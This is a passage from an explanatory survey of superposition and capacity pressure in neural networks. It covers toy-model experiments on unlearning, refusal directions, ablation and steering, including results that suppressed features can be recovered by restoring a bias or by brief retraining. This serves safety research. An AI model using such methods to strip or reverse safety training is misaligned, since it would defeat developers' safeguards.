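# Capacity Pressure and the Entanglement of Safety Features with Capabilities in Neural Networks

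## What superposition is and what the question asks

Superposition means representing more features in a layer of a neural network than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property the network represents, either of its input or of the output it is about to produce, such as a text being about viruses or in French. A layer with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than a thousand features in that layer must let some of their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks trained on artificial data do this under the right conditions.

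Superposition matters for AI safety because developers often want to change one thing about a trained model and leave the rest alone. They may want a language model to lose its knowledge of how to make a pathogen spread more easily, or to learn to refuse requests for such help. If the features behind that knowledge or refusal share directions with the features behind ordinary abilities, changing one may damage the other. This sharing may come from capacity pressure, the incentive to share dimensions when a network has more useful features than dimensions.

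### Features, directions and interference

Most of the relevant experiments concern transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which its layers update one after another. A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input.

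*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as reading from the residual stream and adding its results back. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or feedforward block, multiplies the stream by one weight matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons. For example, the small language models trained for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) have a residual stream of 1,024 numbers and 16 layers, each with 4,096 MLP neurons.

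An activation of 1,024 numbers is a point in 1,024-dimensional space, and on the usual account each feature has a direction in that space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. This claim about networks could be false. The best-known evidence for it comes from word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

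A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. This measurement reflects only that feature if all feature directions are perpendicular. When directions overlap, the measurement also includes a false signal, called interference, from the other features present. Each one contributes its own value multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the direction being read.

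The smallest example has two features and one dimension. The feature "about viruses" adds 1 to a single number, and the feature "about football" subtracts 1. The virus readout applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The football readout flips the sign before applying the ReLU. A text about viruses gives +1, so the virus readout returns 1 and the football readout returns 0. A text about football gives −1, and the outputs are reversed. The readouts are wrong only when a text is about both topics, because the two contributions cancel and both readouts return 0.

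Whether sharing a dimension is worthwhile depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely the features occur. Suppose each topic turns up in one text in a hundred, independently of the other, so that both turn up together in one text in ten thousand. The alternative to sharing is to give viruses the whole dimension and drop football, which fails on every football text. Under the accounting in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), sharing produces a total squared error of 0.0002, fifty times less than the 0.01 for the dedicated dimension. Sharing gives the lower error whenever each feature is present less than half the time. The ReLU is essential, since a linear readout cannot account for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are. With many features and dimensions, the arrangements are more elaborate, but the tradeoff is still between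 representing more features and having less interference.

In this argument, a feature's "capacity" is the share of a layer's dimensions that it has to itself. This is one of seven quantities that Shi and colleagues count in discussions of capacity. The features for viruses and football have half a dimension each. The shares in any layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions.

### Polysemantic neurons

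Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both images of cats and images of cars. If there are more features than neurons, and the features are directions among those neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But not every polysemantic neuron is a sign that features outnumber neurons.

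With two features and two neurons, each feature can have its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron's value depend on both features, so anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time would call them polysemantic. The two directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back recovers both in full. Shi and colleagues describe polysemanticity here as a property of the coordinate system, while superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change.

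The residual stream has no preferred set of axes. MLP neurons do provide one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. It can naturally do this by computing the squares of x + y and x − y and taking a quarter of the difference. The neurons involved respond to both inputs, even though the problem has only two dimensions. Chan thinks superposition probably causes much of the polysemanticity that researchers observe, but he objects that many of them treat the observation and its explanation as the same thing.

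The distinction has practical consequences for anyone editing a model. In the rotated example, deleting one neuron halves the signal of both features. Removing the direction of one feature leaves the other completely intact. Someone who looked only at neurons would conclude that the two are inseparable when they could hardly be more separable. To establish superposition one has to show that the feature directions themselves overlap and that the features can still be read back. In a trained language model that is hard, because nobody has a list of its features to begin with. (Even how common polysemantic neurons are in such models is in dispute.)

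### Four ways to change a model

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what should go, and usually a retain set, with examples of what should stay. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard, under which the model should show none of the knowledge in the forget set and its performance on unrelated tasks should not change. One method trains the model to predict the forget set badly while still predicting the retain set well. Another trains on the retain set while driving the weights away from their old values. A third, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations that forget-set texts produce towards random directions and holds those from retain-set texts in place. Collateral damage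 is any loss of ability that the developer did not intend.

Refusal training also changes weights, but it adds a tendency. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on example conversations or on judgements of which of two answers is better. The result is a chat model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). This training need not remove knowledge, so a model that declines to explain a synthesis may still be able to explain it. Refusal and honesty are both safety dispositions, meaning trained tendencies that developers want.

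Ablation means removing a component to see what depends on it. To ablate a neuron, researchers set its activation to zero. To ablate a direction, they measure how much of each activation lies along it and subtract that part, at every layer and every token. Arditi and colleagues show that the same effect can be made permanent by altering the weights so that no part of the model writes to the direction.

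Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, whereas ablation removes one. The researcher collects activations from two groups of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracts the second group's average from the first's. Adding the resulting vector to the activations as the model runs shifts its behaviour towards the first group, with later layers processing the shifted activations as usual. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the vector's scaling determines the size of the intervention and that the model's parameters stay fixed. The model therefore returns to its old behaviour once the addition stops.

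### Three meanings of entanglement

Overlap between directions matters most clearly for ablation and steering, because both act on directions. Unlearning and refusal training act on weights, where two bodies of knowledge can interfere with each other even when their directions don't overlap. Writers tend to use "entanglement" for both situations and for a third.

In the geometric sense, two features are entangled when their directions are not perpendicular. Superposition is itself a form of entanglement only in this sense.

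Two features can also share the same neurons or weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that training spreads a language model's knowledge over many parameters that serve several contexts, so changing one piece of knowledge may affect unrelated ones. The rotated pair of features above shares both its neurons, but the features' directions are still perpendicular. A careful edit could therefore change one feature without the other, while a careless one would change both.

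Finally, two uses can depend on the same knowledge. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) gives the example of modelling vaccine candidates, which draws on much the same biology as making a virus more transmissible. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both need to know how a viral protein binds to a cell. Removing that knowledge from the model takes it away from the researcher too, however many spare dimensions the network has. Barez and colleagues regard such dual-use knowledge as one of the main limits on unlearning as a safety measure.

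Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement as the degree to which two domains share representations, processing pathways or parameters, which is broad enough to cover most of this. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, instead use the word for the side effects themselves, so when an intervention on one safety behaviour changes another, that change is the entanglement. This is reasonable to measure, and they say they make no claim about its mechanism. But their definition makes it trivially true that entanglement goes with damage, so we can no longer ask whether the two are related.

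### Removing a capability and adding a disposition

The question about capacity is two questions, one about facts and one about tendencies. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes facts that a model should not have, such as the ingredients of a weapon, from tendencies it should not have, such as dishonesty. A reader's comment on the essay adds a third category, skills like programming, which do not reduce to a list of facts.

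Removing a harmful capability from a model, known as unlearning, should, if anything, free some capacity, but it may also remove other things the model has learned. Adding a safety disposition, such as refusing harmful requests, uses capacity. If the layer is already full, the new features must displace old ones or overlap with them, and the model may lose some ability, a loss known as the alignment tax. But the disposition may need very little that is new. A model that already represents the harmfulness of a request and can already decline one mainly needs a connection between the two. So the damage done by unlearning is weak evidence of how much damage refusal training would do, and vice versa.

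### The three links in the argument

Capacity pressure can explain the damage in either case only if capacity is scarce, the scarcity makes safety and capability features overlap, and the overlap causes the damage. Any one of these could be false while the others were true.

An experimenter can easily create scarcity in a toy model by choosing the number of features and the width of the layer. Whether a real model faces scarcity is an empirical question. Chan points out that an environment might contain ten million features while a network 10,000 dimensions wide represents only ten of them, because no others help with its task. Scarcity therefore depends on how many features are useful to the network, and nobody knows how to count those directly.

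A shortage of room forces some features to overlap, but not necessarily safety features with capability features. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a feature may get its own dimension, share one, or go unrepresented, depending on its sparsity and importance. Refusal might be important enough to get its own. Features can also overlap when there is plenty of room, because their meanings are related, as *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) emphasises. Ronchetti lists superposition as one source of dual-use entanglement, alongside shared vocabulary and similar processing in the early layers, neither of which results from a shortage of room. Finding that a safety direction and a capability direction overlap is therefore not enough to show that scarcity is the cause. One would also want to see the overlap shrink when the network has more room.

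When feature directions overlap, strengthening one may inadvertently disturb another, according to *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026). The size of the disturbance depends partly on c, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Ablating the first feature leaves the second with a fraction 1 − c² of its signal. The second therefore loses 1 per cent of its signal when c is 0.1, which would probably have no noticeable effect on the model, and a quarter when c is 0.5. Viruses and football share a single axis with c = −1, so ablating one removes the other entirely. Steering can cause serious interference even when the overlap is slight, because the false signal it creates grows with c rather than c², and also with the strength of the push. When c is 0.1, a push ten times the first feature's normal strength makes the second appear fully present when it is absent.

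A crude enough unlearning method will also harm a model whose features are all perpendicular, and so don't overlap, because it overwrites weights that other features depend on. To isolate the effect of overlap, an experiment would have to keep the data and the method the same and vary only how much the model's features overlap.

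## The argument from limited capacity, worked through in small models

In small networks, researchers can state the capacity argument exactly and measure what happens when they remove a feature from a crowded layer.

Limited capacity can make it impossible for a linear edit to remove one feature without changing any other. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The third direction is then the sum of the other two with its sign reversed. A linear edit that leaves the first two features unchanged must also leave the third unchanged, so it can't remove the third without changing at least one of the others. The same holds in a layer of any size if the remaining features span it, meaning that every direction in the layer is a weighted sum of theirs. A layer with many more features than dimensions will almost always meet that condition.

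Researchers who edit language models have drawn similar conclusions. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls two entities superposed when their activations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer, and infers that an unlearning step aimed at one will also shift the other. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) makes a stronger claim about a method that writes new facts into a model one after another by a fixed formula. Each edit would leave the other facts unchanged if the representations of different facts were perpendicular, but if they overlap, the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits until the model fails.

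These arguments establish that there will be some damage. They don't settle how much, because that depends on how the network arranges its features.

### A network that compresses and reconstructs

Elhage and colleagues studied the arrangement with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The input x is a list of d feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to get m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than d. Column w_i of that matrix is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the values back, with a bias b (a constant that shifts each output) and a ReLU at the end:

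x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, in which each feature counts in proportion to its importance I_i:

loss = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Importance represents how much a feature affects performance on a task. For example, a floppy-ear detector would help an image classifier tell dog breeds apart much more than most other features would.

Without the ReLU, the loss comes down to a sum of two terms:

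Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

The first term is the loss from leaving features out, and it falls to zero when every direction has full length. The second is the loss from interference, which rises as directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more than m features never gives a net reduction in loss. The ReLU changes this because it stops some interference from adding to the loss. When only one feature is present, the ReLU sets any negative false signals in the other outputs to zero, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive ones too. The sparser the features, the larger the share of inputs that are this easy to handle.

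The results follow this reasoning closely in a model with five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features are always present, the network represents the two most important in a dimension each and leaves out the other three. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represents the four most important as two opposed pairs, with each pair sharing one axis, and still leaves out the fifth. At 90 per cent, it represents all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a larger model with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features start sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones do so only as sparsity increases further.

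Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of one feature in a network with two features and a single dimension. They found sharp boundaries between dropping the feature, having it share the dimension with the other feature, and giving it the whole dimension. They compare this to a phase change in physics.

"Importance" here means importance to the training loss, which may have little to do with what developers or the public would call important. Detailed knowledge of how pathogens spread helps to predict only a tiny fraction of the text a language model sees, so it contributes little to the total loss. If the toy model is any guide, such features are the most likely to share their dimensions, and features that training relies on constantly are much less likely to do so. This favours the capacity view.

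### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, gave the share a formula. The capacity of feature i is

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. It gives 1 for a feature perpendicular to every other and 1/2 for each member of an opposed pair. Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity under the name of dimensionality, as Shi and colleagues show by rearranging one formula into the other.

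When all feature directions have length 1, ablating feature i removes a fraction c² of each other feature, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The capacity formula implies that these fractions add up to 1/C_i − 1. Capacity therefore determines the total damage from ablating a feature, but not how that damage is spread across the other features.

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited resource to be divided among features. At the best allocation, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature keeps a full dimension to itself if, even then, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount. A feature gets no capacity if the first small amount would reduce the loss by less. Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra unit of capacity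 reduces the loss by more than the last, every feature ends up with either a full dimension or none.

"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" solves exactly for how a small network whose neurons square their inputs divides its capacity among features. The result depends on kurtosis, written k, a statistic that is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 100 for a feature that is absent 99 times in 100 and otherwise has a fixed size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Let λ be the marginal value of capacity, meaning the benefit per unit of adding a little more. A feature of importance v gets its own dimension when v exceeds λ, is not represented when v falls below 2λ/(k − 1), and shares dimensions with other features when v is in between. At k = 100, the range in which features share covers about a fifty-fold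 difference in importance. At k = 3 or below, there is no such range.

The solution also shows how important a feature must be to be guaranteed a dimension of its own. Suppose there are N features and D dimensions, and one feature is more important than the others, which are all equally important. That feature is guaranteed a full dimension once its importance is (N − 1)/(D − 1) times theirs, however sparse the features are. This ratio is 2.5 for six features and three neurons, and would be about 24 for 100,000 features and 4,096 dimensions. That is not a very high ratio for something like refusal if developers train it hard, but nobody knows how to measure importance in this sense in a language model, and the formula comes from one particular toy model.

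### How large the overlaps have to be

However a network arranges its features, there is a floor under the total overlap. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d greater than m,

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

Shi and colleagues prove this by putting all the products w_i · w_j in a square table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) add up to d. At most m of them can be nonzero, because the directions lie in only m dimensions. The squared entries have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and this sum is smallest, at d²/m, when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves d(d − m)/m as the smallest possible sum of the squared off-diagonal entries.

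The pentagon meets this bound exactly. Each of its five directions has two neighbours at 72 degrees (cosine 0.309) and two other directions at 144 degrees (cosine −0.809). The squared cosines are 0.095 and 0.655, so each feature's overlaps add up to 1.5 and its capacity is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and the five overlap totals add up to 7.5, the value of the bound for d = 5 and m = 2. Ablating any feature in a layer this small does serious damage, because it removes about a tenth of the signal from each of its two neighbours and about two thirds from each of the other two features.

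With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, average capacity is only 0.04, a tenth of what each feature has in the pentagon, so by this measure the layer is far more crowded. But the bound is spread over almost ten billion ordered pairs, so it requires an average squared overlap of only 0.00023. The typical cosine can be as small as about 0.015, which puts the directions about 89 degrees apart. Ablating one feature removes a total of 23 features' worth of signal from the others, but each of them loses only about 0.02 per cent. Steering at ten times a feature's normal strength would add a false signal of 0.15 to a typical other feature.

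The number of features a layer has to hold, which is what most people mean by capacity pressure, has almost no influence on how much a typical pair must overlap. Increasing the number to a million in the same 4,096 dimensions raises the required overlap only from 0.0153 to 0.0156. No number of features can force it above 1/64, which is one over the square root of the width and also the typical overlap between two random directions. Reducing the width to a quarter doubles the required overlap.

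Limited capacity by itself doesn't predict a large overlap between a particular safety feature and a particular capability. This is the weakest point in the usual version of the capacity argument. Removing a safety feature without harming capabilities at all is still impossible, but the damage to any one capability may be too small to notice.

It could still be serious if many small overlaps occur at once, or if a few pairs are much closer than average.

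### Many small overlaps

The false signals in a readout add up. If 100 other features are present at full strength, each with an overlap of 0.015 and a random sign, their combined effect is typically about 0.15. It would take more than 4,000 such features to match a real signal. If all the signs agreed, about 65 would be enough.

Random signs are a fair assumption for ordinary inputs, but an adversary can choose inputs for which the signs agree. Elhage and colleagues tested this on their toy networks, limiting perturbations to a tenth of the average input's size. The networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers are reluctant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, for which there are other good theories.

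The effects of edits can also accumulate. Dangerous knowledge about viruses presumably consists of many features. If r dimensions were removed from a layer of width m, a feature pointing in a random direction would lose on average a fraction r/m of its signal. Removing one dimension out of 4,096 would have a negligible effect, but removing 400 would take about a tenth of the signal, on average, from every other ability that uses the layer. The capacity view is therefore more convincing about broad unlearning than about removing a single direction.

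A layer's capacity also depends on how many features are active at once. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses the largest number of features that a layer of given width can hold before its readouts fail. When the width is large enough compared with the number of features active at once, this limit grows exponentially with the ratio of width to active features. For layers that detect combinations of features, setting the readout's bias at the midpoint reduces the limit to its fourth root, so a layer that could have handled 100 million features handles 100.

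### Pairs that are much closer than average

The packing bound constrains only a total, so it allows two directions to nearly coincide while the other 99,998 spread out. Whether a safety feature has such a close neighbour depends on what training rewards, and the toy networks show fairly specifically how.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always occurred together and on features that never did. Features that occur together tended to become perpendicular, which makes sense because they would otherwise interfere every time they occurred. When there wasn't enough room for this, they lay side by side, and when room was tightest, they merged into one. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions along a shared axis, where the ReLU prevents either from triggering the other's output. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated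 features, the features in each set were almost perpendicular to one another, and the overlap was between the sets.

If language models worked the same way, features of virology that regularly occur together would be fairly well separated, and their worst overlaps would be with subjects that never come up in the same text, such as football. Limited capacity would then cause damage to unrelated and apparently random subjects. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* observes that researchers have mostly attributed the side effects of steering to random superposition of this kind. The next section takes up the rival explanation that directions overlap because their meanings are related, which predicts damage to subjects close to the target.

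Unlearning changes weights rather than activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) extend the argument to weights, though they describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them. They argue that if features overlap in two successive layers, the connections between those features must overlap too. Suppose two features share an axis, in opposite directions, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so an edit that stops the doubling for one feature also stops it for the other.

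They also trained two networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The connections that did useful work agreed between the two, whereas those that merely reflected interference were unrelated. This suggests a test. If collateral damage comes from accidental interference, unlearning the same material from two models trained from different starting points should damage different abilities in each. Damage from shared content should recur. (The features in that experiment were independent, and correlations would make even accidental pairings somewhat more predictable.)

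### What happens when one of a pair is removed

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, set out to remove one feature, B, from a small autoencoder while keeping another, A, whose direction overlaps with B's by a known amount. The network compresses 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature is present one time in ten, independently of the others, with a size between 0.2 and 1. The network has separate matrices for compressing the input (the encoder) and reconstructing it (the decoder), unlike the network of Elhage and colleagues. In the main experiments, Samanta and colleagues chose the angle between A and B and held the encoder fixed while the decoder learned to reconstruct the input.

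They first consider what linear edits can achieve. Ordinary ablation removes everything along B's direction, including A's component in that direction. Another linear edit can remove B and keep all of A, as long as the two directions are not exactly aligned or opposed. But this edit must lengthen some other activation by a factor of at least (1 − c²)^(−1/2), where c is again the cosine of the angle between A and B. The following table compares the two kinds of edit and includes the overlap of 0.015 from the larger example.

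| Size of overlap c | Signal A keeps if B is ablated | Least stretching if A is kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 99.98% | 1.0001 times |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 times |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 times |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.09 times |
| 1 | 0% | impossible |

The stretching matters because other features may lie in the stretched direction, which the proof shows is perpendicular to B in the plane containing A and B. The edit makes anything in that direction point along A. At an overlap of 0.9, a third feature there would appear in A's readout at 0.44 times its own strength before the edit and 2.29 times afterwards. The edit preserves A's signal, but other features can now trigger A's output falsely. This side effect is small at an overlap of 0.5 and becomes prohibitive only when the directions almost coincide, so even quite strong overlap leaves room for a careful edit.

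Samanta and colleagues then measured the damage in 30 networks in which A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction worked, in that the network's B output could no longer tell inputs with B from inputs without it. But the mean squared error on A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457, about what one would get if the A output were stuck at zero. LEACE, a standard formula for erasing a concept so that no linear readout can detect it, did almost the same damage, at 0.0440. (It guarantees the erasure, not the survival of everything else.)

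After the edit, the average error over all 15 features other than B rose from 0.0228 to 0.0276. A accounts for roughly a third of the total increase, and the error on each of the other 14 features rose by about an eighth as much as A's. In this small network, a single edit severely damaged B's close partner, A, and mildly damaged many other features, as expected from the geometry.

### Suppressing the output instead

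The network can be trained to stop outputting B without affecting A, even if the two features lie on the same axis. Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder further, with an added penalty on any B output. The error on A stayed at 0.0203, and the average error over the 15 retained features stayed at 0.0228. With the encoder fixed, each output has its own weights and bias, so training one does not affect the others.

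Overlap does not always make damage inevitable. The opening argument about spanning directions applies to linear edits of the shared representation, so it does not cover a nonlinear output stage or unlearning methods that act there.

The drawback is that B remains in the network. Training pushed the value behind the B output below zero, so the ReLU set the output to zero, although the ideal response to the penalty would only have shrunk it to a seventeenth of its normal size. The presence of B still raised the value entering the ReLU. In a larger set of 100 networks with opposed directions, Samanta and colleagues restored one number, B's old bias. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it, for which 0.5 is guesswork. Restoring the bias raised it from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1 per cent false alarms,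 the output detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B. Restoring B's output weights as well brought back its original function exactly.

Another patch, taking the absolute value of the hidden score, made the output larger but useless. On a shared axis, this patch responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone, and its AUROC on mixed inputs was 0.159, far worse than guessing. A rise in a suppressed output therefore does not prove that the knowledge has come back.

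Restoring the bias recovered B just as well when A and B had started at right angles (AUROC 0.811), so B's recovery didn't depend on the two sharing a direction. It worked less well in networks that had learned their own encoder, where AUROC was 0.795 before suppression, 0.540 after it, and only 0.658 once the bias was restored. With an extra trainable layer, it hardly worked at all. A later section covers whether real language models hide unlearned knowledge in the same way.

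### When the encoder can change

Keeping the encoder fixed guarantees that B's representation survives, so training the encoder too is a more informative experiment. When the encoder learned at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then had no effect, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the hidden activations) did little better than guessing.

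The error on the retained features also fell, to 0.0152. Most of this improvement came from letting the encoder learn, since networks trained the same way without the penalty on B reached 0.0165. The remaining difference is small, but it is consistent with the capacity view, which predicts that giving up B frees some capacity for the other features.

The other 15 outputs were evidently driving B out because it interfered with them. In a further experiment, Samanta and colleagues started from the suppressed networks and trained only those 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's own output. B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0025 when B still occurred in the inputs, but stayed at exactly 0.2 when B was set to zero in every input. Training only B's own output left its direction at 0.176.

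They explain this with a theorem for a simplified case in which B is independent of the retained features and the rest of the network stays fixed. In this case, the reconstruction error that B causes in the other outputs is proportional to the squared length of the part of B's direction that affects those outputs. Training on those outputs shrinks that part and leaves any other part unchanged. This is the clearest evidence in these small models for the third link in the capacity argument, that overlap causes harm. It also shows that training can repair some of the harm, provided that the training data contain the features that interfere.

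Even then, a more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, could still detect B with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the hidden numbers lowered this to 0.502, which is about chance.

### How often opposed pairs arise

Samanta and colleagues imposed the opposed pair in most of these experiments, which leaves open how often training would produce it. In 1,200 further runs, they let the encoder learn from the start, with hidden layers of 2 to 16 dimensions and several levels of sparsity. They also varied how often A and B occurred together, using a gate that removed one of them with a set probability whenever both were due to appear in the same input.

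With the gate off, the directions of A and B ended up nearly opposite (a cosine below −0.9) in 13 of 240 runs, or 5.4 per cent. The share rose to 25.4, 31.7 and 37.1 per cent at gate probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and to 48.3 per cent when A and B never occurred together.

If 16 features paired off at random, A and B would be partners in one run out of 15, or 6.7 per cent. When the two features were unrelated, close overlap between them was about as rare as this. It became common only when the data favoured that pairing. The experiment therefore separates the first two links of the capacity argument, since a shortage of room creates a need for partners while the statistics of the data largely determine which features are paired. One confound is that the gate also makes A and B individually a little rarer. It reduces the frequency of features that would otherwise be present half the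 time to three eighths, but the change is tiny for very sparse features.

### Unlearning part of a logical formula

Penalising one output is a simple form of unlearning. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested three established unlearning methods on networks small enough that a person can read what they have learned from their weights. Each network has two layers and learns a Boolean formula, such as one with four clauses of four variables each. A clause is true when all its variables are true, and the network should respond when at least one clause is true. Some neurons detect one or more clauses, while others suppress false positives.

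The task was to make the network miss one clause, the target, and still recognise the others. Gradient ascent trains the network to do badly on the target. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network's weights. Distillation trains a fresh network to imitate the old one on examples without the target. Kodama and colleagues tuned each method so that the network missed the target every time while recognising as much of the rest as possible.

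They then trained each network further and counted the steps until it recognised the target again 80 per cent of the time. With examples of the target, the median was 7 steps after gradient ascent, 10 after the task-vector method and 17 after distillation. Surprisingly, training on the other clauses alone also restored the target in 83 per cent of networks after the task-vector method, at a median of 14 steps, and in 46 per cent after gradient ascent. After distillation, it never did so within the 60 steps allowed.

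The difference comes from how far the weights ended up from the originals. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method barely moved them, leaving a cosine distance of at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. The distilled networks, which started from random weights, were at a distance of about 1. Kodama and colleagues also tracked which way the weights moved during recovery. After the task-vector method, almost all of the movement directly reversed the erasure, which random drift wouldn't do. The weights for the retained clauses moved back by about as much as those for the target.

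The erasure had shifted weights for clauses it was supposed to leave alone, and training on those clauses reversed the shift for the target as well. The effect was stronger when clauses shared variables. The proportion of networks in which training on other clauses failed to restore the target fell from 54 to 17 per cent for gradient ascent, and from 17 per cent to zero for the task-vector method. However, clauses that share variables also share content, and Kodama and colleagues didn't vary the width of the network. Their experiment therefore shows that two pieces of knowledge can be entangled in the weights, but not that limited capacity caused the entanglement.

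One result may have more to do with limited capacity. When Kodama and colleagues trained the distilled networks on all the clauses together, including the target, the networks did not relearn the target within 60 steps. The researchers suggest that the networks had settled into an encoding of the other clauses that couldn't easily accommodate another. Capacity pressure would have a similar effect on a newly added ability, but slow learning could have other causes.

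### What the small models leave out

The most obvious difference is size, which exaggerates the problem in small models. Sixteen features in four dimensions must have a typical overlap of at least 0.45, about thirty times the 0.015 in the larger example. Ablating one feature then removes an average of 20 per cent of another feature's signal, compared with 0.02 per cent in the larger layer. Experiments on such small networks can show that a mechanism exists, but not how strong it is in a language model.

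Another simplification has the opposite effect. The toy autoencoder mainly stores features and reads them back, whereas a language model must also compute new features from old ones, which takes more room. Shi and colleagues review results for certain families of yes-or-no tasks. For these tasks, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number a network of fixed depth can compute grows at most roughly as the square of the width. A model could therefore have plenty of room to store features but too little to compute them.

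The features in these models are also mostly independent, whereas real features are correlated in complicated ways. And a language model has many layers, so a feature that shares its direction with others in one layer may be well separated in another. The packing bound applies to each layer separately and doesn't show which features the model uses there.

Even in a toy model, features can share a neuron when there is no shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which every feature could have had its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron anyway, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity kept them there.

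Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that some of the neat geometry is specific to their model. Samanta and colleagues tried restoring a bias in a tiny transformer and found that the probability of the suppressed token rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They also caution that raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so the increase doesn't show whether knowledge had returned.

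None of these networks has anything like a safety disposition. They lose a feature or a clause, so they model the removal of a capability. The results therefore apply much more directly to unlearning than to the alignment tax.

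## Two rival views: shared content and separable safeguards

The capacity view attributes the overlap between features to a shortage of dimensions. Some researchers think features overlap mainly because they are related, in which case a wider network would have much the same overlaps. Others think that safety training adds only a small mechanism and leaves the model's capabilities unchanged. If they are right, the main danger is that someone can easily remove that mechanism.

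### Directions that follow meaning

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued in the 1980s that related things should have overlapping representations, because making them perpendicular would sacrifice automatic generalisation, one of the main attractions of distributed representations. If the directions for "dog" and "wolf" partly overlap, whatever a network learns to do with one applies partly to the other.

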